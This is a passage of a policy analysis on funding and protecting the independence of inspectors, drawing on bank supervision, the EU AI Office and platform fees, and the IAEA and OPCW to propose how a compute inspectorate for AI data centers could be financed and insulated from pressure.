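The OCC supervises American banks with a federal charter. Banks with a state charter answer to both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). All of these agencies send examiners into banks to read documents, evaluate loans and question managers. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company, to these examiners. The rule on later jobs is stricter for bank examiners than for nuclear inspectors. A bank's senior examiner generally can't work for that bank for a year after leaving government.

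The FDIC collects deposit insurance premiums from all banks, whoever their main regulator is, and the Federal Reserve earns most of its income from the loans and securities it holds. The American Banker opinion piece *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest* points out that the OCC is the only federal banking agency that depends almost entirely on fees from the companies it oversees. Larger banks pay higher fees, which the OCC calls assessments. Because Congress doesn't appropriate the money, the OCC can keep working through a government shutdown. But the legislature loses its hold over a regulator funded this way, according to a law article excerpted in beSpacific's *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*.

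When a bank gives up its national charter, the OCC loses the whole fee. *The Funding of Bank Supervision*, a 2006 article in the FDIC's journal, warned that as national and state charters became more alike, the authorities that grant them were increasingly competing for banks on the cost of supervision.

Banks do switch charters, though often for ordinary reasons. In 2019 Fifth Third, one of the largest US banks, moved from a state charter to a national one, saying it wanted to deal with the OCC instead of going state by state. Most switches since the financial crisis have gone the other way, with small community banks moving to state charters (Mullin 2019), under which supervision tends to be cheaper.

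A more worrying example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and was also funded by their fees. Senate investigators found that one bank, Washington Mutual, provided between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Washington Mutual collapsed the next year, in the largest bank failure in American history, and the Senate investigation largely blamed regulators who had delayed action. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

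### Whether fees make examiners lenient

A regulator with other sources of money might have treated Washington Mutual the same way, so evidence from many banks would be better. Such evidence is hard to get because banks that pay higher fees are usually bigger, and examiners may treat them differently for reasons other than the fees. A bank that expects trouble may also choose a lenient regulator in advance.

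Kisin and Manela (2014) studied funding directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, and in August 2025 Manela's *Working papers* page still listed it under "Not so working papers". It would be a weak basis for designing an inspectorate.

There is stronger evidence that examiners can differ in strictness even when they apply the same rules. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at the same state-chartered bank, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. They alternate on schedule regardless of the bank's health, so if both sets of examiners applied the same standard, they should on average have lowered its rating equally often.

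In examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly undid the downgrades. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and have six components. The gap was widest on the quality of management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios during the federal examiners' turns. Some banks tidied up their books before a federal examination, so the real difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

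The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were much more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. These results may not apply to a few enormous companies, because the rotation included only banks with a rating of 1 or 2, and most were small.

It is less clear whether fees caused the leniency. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues partly attributed the gap to regulatory capture in an early version of their work (2012), and a summary on Sumit Agarwal's website, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), suggested that state departments may cater to banks because they rely on fees from them. But the 2013 version attributes the gap mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, with unemployment as the strongest factor, and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. It found no support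 for corruption, including the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State and federal agencies differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of fees.

The rotation itself also weakened supervision. Before it began, state and federal regulators both oversaw a bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that taking turns was significantly more lenient than having the tougher examiner there every time. Alternating a national and an international inspectorate at the same data centers would save operators some trouble, but the stricter inspectorate would probably lose some of its influence.

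The best evidence on what happens when a company can take its fees to another regulator comes from banks that switched. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) tested whether switching improved a bank's rating or whether improving banks were the ones that switched. He used differences in the fees that authorities charge, which can lead a bank to switch whatever its condition. Banks got better ratings after they switched, and the effect was large for both national and state charters. Switchers also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that their new regulators had been too generous.

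The improvement appears with both kinds of charter, so it probably doesn't come from one lenient regulator. An authority may not want to start with a bad rating for a fee-paying bank it has just gained, though an examiner who is new to the bank may also miss problems. Since Congress restricted switching in 2010, a bank under a serious enforcement order generally can't change its charter unless the regulators agree on a plan to fix the problem.

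### Whether a data center could take its fee elsewhere

A reactor owner can't move the reactor or choose another inspectorate, and if it closes the plant, the other plants make up the lost fees. A bank can change regulators without moving offices, which leaves its old regulator with less money. These differences seem to matter more than whether companies or taxpayers fund the inspectors.

A data center is somewhere in between. The owner won't move the building or its power connection, but can ship the chips and can move the work much faster. A company that disliked one country's inspectors could start its next training run in another country within days, if it had enough chips there. It could also build its next data center there.

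The fee alone probably wouldn't make any company leave. The chips for a site with 100,000 H100s cost around $3 billion, so a fee as large as a reactor's annual charge would be about 0.2% of that. Companies are more likely to leave because inspectors hold up a training run or want to see secret code. The fee matters because an inspectorate funded by it would lose income when companies left, and its director would know this when deciding how strict to be.

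The problem is worse when there are few payers. If ten operators split the cost of a $100 million inspectorate equally and one leaves, the other nine each pay $11.1 million instead of $10 million. That 11% increase gives them a reason to leave too. By contrast, when one of 95 reactors closes, the others pay about 1% more.

The United States could easily prevent this within its borders by having one national inspectorate that charges the same fee everywhere. If each state had its own inspectorate, operators could threaten to build in another state. Large data centers bring construction work and local tax revenue, and state inspectors might come to care about these the way state bank examiners cared about unemployment.

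Because operators can move between countries, the fee has to attach to something they can't easily take with them. Governments could collect it when a chip is sold. Only a few companies design the leading chips, and the buyer would pay wherever it planned to install them. The main way to avoid the fee would be to buy from a supplier outside the system, such as Huawei. Governments could also charge companies for access to customers in their country, much as the European Union charges large online platforms based elsewhere. A company that trained its models abroad would still have to pay to sell them in that country. This wouldn't work for military projects or secret training runs, which have no customers.

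However, collecting a fee from a company abroad doesn't get an inspector into its building. BIS officers already have this problem. A government could make the right of entry a condition of selling the chips, but it would have to be willing to block further sales if the buyer later refused entry.

Export licensing could also support a rule, like the one for banks, that bars an operator from moving chips out of the country while inspectors are investigating a discrepancy at the site. Stopping the operator from running its next job elsewhere would be much harder, because that wouldn't require shipping anything.

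The simplest protection is to copy the NRC by having the legislature set the inspectorate's budget and dividing the cost among whichever operators remain. The legislature could approve the budget for several years at a time to avoid the NRC's trouble with shutdowns. If an operator left, the other operators' bills would rise and the country would lose investment, but the inspectors' salaries would be safe. Ministers might still pressure the inspectors in order to keep the investment, so the inspectorate's director would also need some protection against dismissal.

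## The European AI Office and the fee on large platforms

The European Union already regulates technology companies based mostly in other countries. The general EU budget funds the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The largest platforms pay an annual fee to fund the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on online content. Anyone drafting a levy to fund compute inspectors could learn a lot from this fee, partly because Meta and TikTok sued over it and won.

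### Whether the AI Office can inspect a data center

The Office's enforcement powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate the models, order changes and fine developers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

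Some of these powers come close to counting chips, though lawmakers didn't write them for that purpose. Developers have to document how much computing it took to train each model and how long the training lasted, and the Office can ask for those records. However, the records contain the developer's own figures, for one model at a time. They don't include how many chips the developer has or what the other chips were doing, so they wouldn't help much in finding an undeclared training run.

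The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a serious risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. But the access has to suit the evaluation's purpose of examining a model. An evaluator might learn which chips run that model, but would have no obvious basis for asking about the rest of the building.

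Amendments in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave officials the right to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can ask for police help if the company obstructs them, though in some countries they need a judge's permission to enter. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

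This right covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not the models underneath them. The system must also come from the same company as its model, or be part of a very large platform or search engine. So the Office could in principle enter a Google-owned data center in Ireland while investigating a Google chatbot. It probably couldn't enter one whose owner only rents chips to the chatbot's developer, and it certainly couldn't enter one in Texas. Even at the Irish site, a wrong chip count wouldn't break the AI Act, because the act doesn't limit how many chips a company may have or require it to declare them.

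A compute law could reuse most of this wording. It would have to apply the right of entry to any building that holds declared chips, regardless of who owns the building or uses the chips, and make a false declaration an offense.

### Staff on short contracts

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Politis reports that the two units responsible for enforcement have 71 people between them.

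The European Commission hopes to add about 40 more staff to those units in 2027, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It is seeking several kinds of specialist, including people who know AI chips, training infrastructure and the hardware supply chain. The Office may therefore soon employ a few people who could do a compute inspector's job, although it would hire them to supervise AI models and systems.

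All the new jobs are for contract agents, who start on one-year contracts and can stay for at most six years. The Commission can postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the EU's budget negotiations. This is an odd way to staff an enforcement team, because EU law classes these posts as auxiliary, while the July amendments urged the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

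The six-year limit resembles the NRC's seven-year limit for resident inspectors. The NRC can move its inspector to another plant, but a contract agent has to find another kind of post or leave, possibly for a company the Office supervises. Yearly renewals also give managers a lot of influence over an agent whose findings might embarrass them.

Low pay makes hiring harder. Basic pay for the specialist jobs starts at very roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month, well below what the UK's AI Security Institute has offered for senior technical posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The later figure of more than 140 suggests that the Office either missed this target or lost staff.

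The Office is part of a Commission department, so it doesn't have its own budget as an independent agency would. Its 140 staff would cost about €21 million a year if we roughly assume an average of €150,000 each, including overheads. Computing and outside contracts would add to that total.

The Office's position within the European Commission also creates a conflict like the one at the US Commerce Department. The Commission has the Office promote AI in Europe as well as police it, and the Commission negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

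### Outside experts

The Office can make up for some of its missing expertise by using outsiders. In each case the Commission chooses them, but the rules on independence and payment differ:

| Outsider | Independence rule | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert appointed for a model evaluation (Article 92) | Commission weighs the expert's ties to AI developers, including contracts over at least the past 12 months | Commission |
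| Member of the scientific panel (Article 68) | Must be independent of every AI provider | Commission, or possibly a member state that asks for advice |
| Contractor providing technical support | Commission can reject bidders with conflicting interests | Commission |
| Approved testing body for high-risk systems | Must be independent of the provider it assesses | The provider, directly |

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members to two-year terms in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on how to evaluate models and can formally alert the Office to serious risks, which gives it grounds to start an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint a panel member directly to carry out an evaluation. To appoint other experts, it must issue an open call, use a list drawn from an earlier call or go through procurement.

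Contractors can do longer technical projects. In 2025 the Commission advertised about €9 million of contracts to help assess AI risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The work mostly involved testing models, so it would help little with checking seals or serial numbers.

The 12-month rule for evaluation experts only requires the Commission to take past contracts into account. An outright ban would exclude many of the people who have experience with the most advanced models, because they gained it by working for developers. This compromise is less necessary for compute inspectors, since many people learn to run servers without working for an AI company.

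A developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A compute inspectorate could copy this rule, since operators have a legitimate interest in keeping a competitor's consultant out of their data halls. Letting operators reject inspectors without evidence would be much riskier.

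Among the outsiders in the table, the inspected company pays only the testing bodies. Under the July amendments, the Commission assigns them the work and can take it away immediately if they do it badly. This should reduce the pressure to please the company, which can't reward a lenient body with more of this work. Some pressure remains, because the same body may want to sell the company other services.

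### How the platform fee works

The Digital Services Act puts the Commission in charge of supervising very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what this supervision will cost and divides the amount among the companies. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains that the division is based on each service's average monthly users. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

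When the cap reduces one company's fee, the others have to cover the difference, up to their own caps. Suppose supervision costs €40 million and there are three platforms:

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly EU users | 200 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Share of the cost by users | €16 million | €16 million | €8 million |
| Worldwide net income | €80 billion | €20 billion | Loss |
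| Cap | €40 million | €10 million | €0 |
| Fee | €30 million | €10 million | €0 |

Platform A has 40% of the users but pays 75% of the bill, while Platform C pays nothing, however much work it causes. Meta and TikTok complained about this effect.

The cap seems to have determined Meta's fee. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta estimated its fee for 2024 at €11 million. Meta made a profit of about €22 billion in 2022, the last full year before the Commission set the first fees in November 2023, and the 0.05% cap on that profit comes to €11 million.

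### Why Meta and TikTok won

Both companies challenged those first fees at the EU's General Court. Meta argued that the Commission should have used the profits of Meta's European subsidiary instead of the whole group's. TikTok said the Commission had counted some people twice, once on their phones and once on their laptops.

On September 10, 2025, the court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but on narrower grounds. The regulation on calculating the fees, which the Commission adopted in March 2023, was a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. But the Commission put the method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, which are implementing acts that Parliament can't block. Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee* (2025)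 identifies this as the error. The user count largely determines how the companies share the bill, so the court thought the method belonged in the delegated act.

The companies still had to pay, because the court found nothing wrong with that duty and kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Brussels Signal quotes a response that the ruling required only "a formal correction". Unless someone appealed, the judgments became final in late November 2025, so the Commission had until about late November 2026 to put the counting method into a delegated act and issue new decisions.

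A correction of that kind may not end the dispute. The judges didn't decide whether it was fair to use third-party data to measure user numbers (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). The companies could raise the same complaint against the new decisions.

### Drafting a compute levy

The Commission lost because it had put a formula in the wrong kind of legal act, a mistake it could have easily fixed in 2023. A compute levy also needs a careful definition of what it charges for. The drafters would have to decide how many older chips count as one new one, on which date operators count them, and whether the owner or the customer pays for rented chips. They should put all of this in the law itself, or in whatever kind of rule the law requires for it. The law should also require operators to keep paying while they sue, because an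 inspectorate can't go two years without paying salaries while it waits for a judgment.

Chips should be easier to count than users, since they have serial numbers and inspectors would be counting them anyway. Charging by the chip gives operators only a very weak reason to declare fewer. If an inspectorate costing $100 million a year charged for five million chips, the fee would be $20 per chip per year, which is trivial next to the price of an H100, so an operator who hid chips would almost certainly have some other reason.

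The profit cap would be a mistake because some leading AI developers have run large losses while buying or renting very large numbers of chips. Under the platform formula, they would pay nothing, and more profitable competitors would cover their share. If legislators want to protect small operators, they could exempt those with fewer than a set number of chips.

### Whether AI developers should pay the AI Office

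The amended AI Act has no annual fee like the one for platforms. Besides charging the testing fees, the Office can recover the full cost of its work on AI systems from a company that broke the rules. This power can't pay for routine supervision, because companies that follow the rules owe nothing under it, and it doesn't cover the Office's main work on general-purpose models.

The best argument for an annual fee is that it could pay for permanent staff. The Commission can't yet promise the 40 jobs it has advertised for 2027, because they depend on the EU budget. The cost to developers would be small. If the 71 current enforcement staff and the 40 new ones cost €150,000 each, ten developers could cover them all for about €1.7 million apiece.

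One objection is that Google and Meta would pay twice, since they already pay the platform fee and the two sets of officials may examine the same product. The July amendments make the platform rules the starting point for assessing AI built into a very large platform. The Commission could avoid charging twice by subtracting whatever the platform fee already covers. Smaller developers might also find the new fee a burden, though an exemption would solve that.

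The political objection is harder to answer because most of the companies paying would be American, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considers unfair to American technology companies. Funding the Office from the general budget avoids a dispute over the fee, although the fines the Office can impose may well provoke the same threat. A compute levy would have the same problem in any country whose largest data centers belong to foreign companies. It would be easier to defend if domestic operators paid the same amount per chip and the government published how it spent the money.

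## International inspectors paid by member states: the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies

Governments might accept a levy more easily if the money went to an inspectorate they controlled jointly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works roughly this way. Its 180 member states fund it and supervise it through a 35-country Board of Governors. Most have also agreed to safeguards, in which IAEA inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons.

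### What the IAEA spends on inspection

The budget figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the number of agreements comes from its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA also published the counts of visits and sites, and Nuclear Engineering International reported the number of days in the field.

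| | Latest figure |
| --- | --- |
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million |
| Share of it for nuclear verification, 2026 | €171.4 million |
| States with safeguards agreements, June 2025 | 191 |
| Inspections and other field checks, 2024 | Over 3,000 |
| Facilities and other locations checked, 2024 | Over 1,300 |
| Days inspectors spent in the field, 2023 | Over 14,000 |

The number of inspectors is less certain. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion piece, refers to some 800, but that probably covers the whole safeguards department, including analysts, laboratory scientists and equipment technicians. If all 800 were inspectors, they would have averaged less than 18 days each in the field in 2023. The IAEA has had roughly 300 inspectors in the past, and with that number the average would be about 47 days.

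Dividing the IAEA's 2026 verification budget by its 2023 field days gives about €12,000 per day. At the NRC's hourly rate, an eight-hour day costs about $2,700. But the NRC rate spreads costs over office work as well as visits, while the IAEA figure includes laboratories, cameras, satellite images and all the analysis in Vienna, and divides the total by field days alone. Anyone comparing cost estimates for compute inspectors should check which method each one uses.

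### Hiring inspectors and keeping them loyal

The IAEA advertises its inspector jobs and employs the inspectors itself. Most have a degree in a subject such as nuclear engineering, physics or chemistry, and many have worked for a national regulator, laboratory or power company. New inspectors train for several months. The agency's statute requires it to put competence and integrity first when hiring, while also recruiting from many countries and considering how much each country contributes to the agency.

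An inspector who joins from her country's nuclear program may still feel loyal to it. The statute therefore forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Inspectors must also keep what they learn confidential. The agency pays and promotes them, so their governments have no formal say in either.

A group of specialists in Vienna plans the checks for each country, and several levels of management review the group's general approach. An inspector who wanted to protect her own country would therefore usually have to mislead colleagues from other countries.

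Fixed-term contracts weaken these protections, because an inspector who expects to return to a ministry at home has a reason not to upset it. IAEA contracts usually start at three years, and professional staff normally leave after about seven, although the agency has let many inspectors stay longer.

The head of an agency can also have a personal reason to please a member state. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory". The terms allow visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already on site, but only at declared sites. A stricter agreement called the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia hasn't signed, would also cover undeclared sites. Grossi was running for UN secretary-general at the time, and the United States could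 have vetoed him. He may have sincerely thought the terms were good, since they gave inspectors more access than Saudi Arabia's existing agreement did. A compute inspectorate could avoid suspicion about its director's motives by barring the director from other international posts for a few years after leaving.

### How a state refuses an inspector

The IAEA can't send an inspector to a country that hasn't accepted her. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the director general sends the government her name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to answer. If it refuses, the agency has to propose someone else. The government doesn't have to give a reason, and it can withdraw its acceptance at any time. The Additional Protocol speeds this up a little by treating three months of silence as acceptance. If a government refuses so many people that inspections suffer,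 the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

This gives states some protection against spies, but it also lets them remove the inspectors who know their programs best. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors who, according to Grossi, made up about a third of the agency's core group for the country. The IAEA (2025) listed the withdrawal among the actions that significantly obstructed its work there.

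A compute treaty could let each government refuse a few inspectors a year without explanation and require evidence for any further refusals. It could also make a refusal take effect only after the inspector has finished any investigation she has already started.

### Dues, donations and borrowed experts

Member states fund the IAEA's regular budget through assessed contributions. Each state's share depends mostly on the size of its economy, so a state can't legally reduce its bill because it disliked an inspection report. But the members together set the size of the budget. For 2026 and 2027, the agency's staff proposed a budget that would keep up with inflation, but the members froze the budget in cash terms. The freeze cut €51 million from the proposal over two years, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was at a record high.

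The IAEA lists €159.4 million of operational work for 2026, across all its programs, that its regular budget doesn't cover and voluntary contributions must fund. Donors can usually choose which projects to support, so a government might pay for new cameras at a rival's facilities but not for better checks on an ally.

Relying on donations also causes resentment among members who joined for reasons other than verification. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget, leaving help for developing countries to depend on donations. Verification gets 39% of the operating budget, which is the largest share but not most of it. An AI agency that offered poorer countries access to computing power in return for joining would probably face the same complaint.

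Governments also lend the IAEA experts free of charge, mainly for technical projects. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it estimate how quickly a state could build and run a hidden nuclear facility. The agency uses such estimates to decide how much to check each country, so a single lender could be tempted to skew them. Doing so unnoticed would have been hard because the 13 countries included both Russia and the United States. An AI agency could use a similar group to estimate how many chips it would take to train a dangerous model, and how long they would have to run.

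Borrowing the inspectors themselves is riskier. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and paid their salaries. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors had to be UN employees.

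### Late payments

The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency wouldn't be able to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon, and the crisis was continuing in September. A similar cash shortage in 2023 ended when members responded in 2024. If both countries paid nothing for a year and the IAEA spread the loss evenly, verification alone would lose about €77 million.

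Members more than two years behind can lose their vote. A country that always pays a year late keeps its vote, but the IAEA has to pay its inspectors every month. In August, Grossi was asked about American arrears to the wider UN. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* quotes him as saying that the dues are an obligation, but that he didn't find it "illogical" for a large payer unhappy with the institution to withhold them.

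An AI agency would be more exposed to this pressure. As nuclear-armed states, the United States and China open only selected civilian facilities to the IAEA, so its inspectors rarely find anything that could embarrass its two largest contributors. The same two countries have most of the world's AI chips, so an AI agency with a similar scale of dues would get nearly half of its money from the countries it inspected most. Members could reduce the risk by paying a year's dues in advance into a reserve, or by funding the agency through a fixed charge on every chip sold.

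### Iran since June 2025

Even a well-funded international agency can't get its inspectors into a site if the host government refuses. Israel attacked Iran between June 13 and 24, 2025, and hit several nuclear facilities. The United States struck three on June 22. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it stopped inspections in Iran when the attacks began. Iran then passed a law that set conditions on further cooperation, and the U.S. government called those conditions "undue" (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

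By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025), but Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones. A new war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes. In March, with inspections stopped throughout the country, the IAEA (2026) said it could no longer give assurances that Iran hadn't diverted its declared nuclear material. Since the war began, inspectors seem to have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

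The inspectors most want to check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, last located at the bombed sites. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), the IAEA believes this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Outlook India reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025 but has never let inspectors visit. The agency can still learn a little from outside, and Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

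Iran says it is refusing inspections for security reasons. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could return only after the war had definitively ended and Iran's other conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he also thought the inspection request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026) describes a related complaint that Grossi had let the agency's technical reports become part of the political case for attacking Iran.

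This argument isn't absurd, though it would be convenient for a government with something to hide. An attacker could use a report that one hall had survived, or that the uranium was in a particular tunnel, to decide where to strike next. The IAEA sends such reports to its board in confidence, but the United States sits on that board, and news agencies regularly obtain copies.

Western governments answer that Iran agreed to inspections and that nothing technical prevents them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, quotes the United States, Britain, France and Germany as saying inspectors "have been ready to return for a long time now". On September 9 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but that didn't reopen the sites to inspectors.

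Governments that feared attacks on their data centers could make the same argument. Although attackers can usually find a large data center's address on their own, inspection records might also show them which hall holds the newest chips, or where the power and cooling are vulnerable. A compute inspectorate could keep floor plans in a jointly sealed safe at the site and tell its members only whether the chip count matched the declaration. That would limit what an attacker could learn, but it would also make the inspectors' work harder for members to judge.

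### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Assessed contributions from member states fund its inspections of civilian chemical plants. But a country with chemical weapons to destroy generally has to reimburse the OPCW for monitoring their storage and destruction, including costs such as travel and inspectors' pay. The government can't use these payments to choose lenient inspectors, because the money goes to the organization.

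The main problem has been that the OPCW had to send inspectors first and collect the money later. Slow reimbursement contributed to a cash shortage in 2001 that forced it to reduce inspections. Most of this reimbursement income has since disappeared, because the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. Reimbursement might suit resident inspectors at very large data centers, where the cost of each post is predictable, as long as the host country paid in advance.

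Most OPCW staff can serve for only seven years. The limit spreads jobs among member states and keeps inspectors from getting too comfortable in their jobs, but it also forces out people with rare experience of chemical weapons. The organization has sometimes rehired former inspectors on short contracts. Losing experienced inspectors would probably matter less for compute monitoring, because AI hardware changes so quickly that inspectors would need to update their knowledge regularly anyway.

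The convention also has a better rule on refusing inspectors than the IAEA's standard agreement. A government can reject names on the OPCW's list, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team once the OPCW has notified it of the inspection. Under a similar rule, a data center operator that learned an especially thorough inspector was coming would be too late to have her replaced.

None of this protects the agency's director. In 2002 the member states dismissed the OPCW's first director general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani thought they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which might have complicated the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get his job back. A compute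 inspectorate would need a rule allowing its director to be dismissed only for stated misconduct, and a tribunal that could rule on any dismissal before it took effect.

### An IAEA for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test the most advanced models, then build a network for sharing methods and results. Governments would agree on common standards at international AI summits. The agency would then start monitoring compliance, mostly through published documents and remote technical means. It would try out inspections of data centers only in the last phase.

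The phases start with testing partly because critics say governments don't agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Belfield replies that tests would produce evidence about these dangers. He treats inspection as a long-term goal because governments find it politically difficult, and because the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on an inspection model.

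On that schedule, an agency founded in 2027 would have its model agreement in 2040, and AI companies could train many generations of models in the meantime. The IAEA did inspect a small reactor in Norway in 1962, five years after its founding. The OPCW began inspections within weeks of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect, because a preparatory commission had already spent four years hiring and training people, but negotiating that convention had taken more than a decade. Governments that want compute inspectors soon could set up a similar commission now and let it practice at volunteer sites while they negotiate the limits.

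It also seems wrong to leave all inspection until last. Remote monitoring of workloads depends on technology that is still at the pilot stage, but inspectors can already check chips' serial numbers against a list. Belfield's separate proposal on chip exports partly addresses this. It would create a registry of advanced chips, followed by random physical audits of the companies that make, sell and use them. Those auditors could become the agency's first inspectors.

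The export proposal would also give the agency some leverage, because countries that didn't meet its standards couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling wouldn't help them for long, since each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. The threat might work well on a country like the United Arab Emirates, which imports its chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design them. It would also affect China less than Belfield's argument suggests, because export controls already restrict China's purchases and it is building its own supply.

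Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, partly because the allies would worry about Chinese espionage. Such an agency could check that chips sold to its members stayed where they were supposed to be. It couldn't verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, the agreement that would most need inspectors.

A cheaper alternative, which Belfield also discusses, is an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries' rules and enforcement. It would rely mostly on national inspectorates, so it would need fewer international staff and expose fewer secrets, but each member would have to trust the others' inspectors. The organization could check those inspectors' work through back-checks, in which its own team reinspects a random sample of sites soon after the national inspectors leave.

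### Australia as a verifier

The two rivals might accept inspectors from a country that competes with neither. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia is well placed to help because it has no leading AI company. Australian inspectors would have no such company to protect, and Australia has no advanced program that could use a rival's secrets. The article recommends that the government fund verification research and contribute to an international body, rather than have Australia inspect the world alone.

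Australia has some relevant experience. It helped rescue the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 by taking the stalled text to the UN General Assembly, and it hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. It also has 160 data centers, with 90 more in development, where researchers could test methods such as recognizing AI training from patterns of electricity use. But its new AI Safety Institute has only A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit verification role.

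The Lowy Institute concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, which considerably weakens the argument about secrets. Australia couldn't do much with the details of a Chinese training run itself, but it shares intelligence closely with the United States, which could use them. Australia may also want to attract investment from the American companies whose data centers its inspectors would visit.

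Pairing Australia with a country that China trusts might help, though a similar arrangement went badly in Korea. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to supervise the 1953 armistice, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Their joint teams watched ports for forbidden military reinforcements but often split along Cold War lines. The American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956, saying the other side was evading them in the North. Compute inspectors could avoid some of this deadlock if each team member could report a discrepancy without the others' consent.

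### Secrets and nationality

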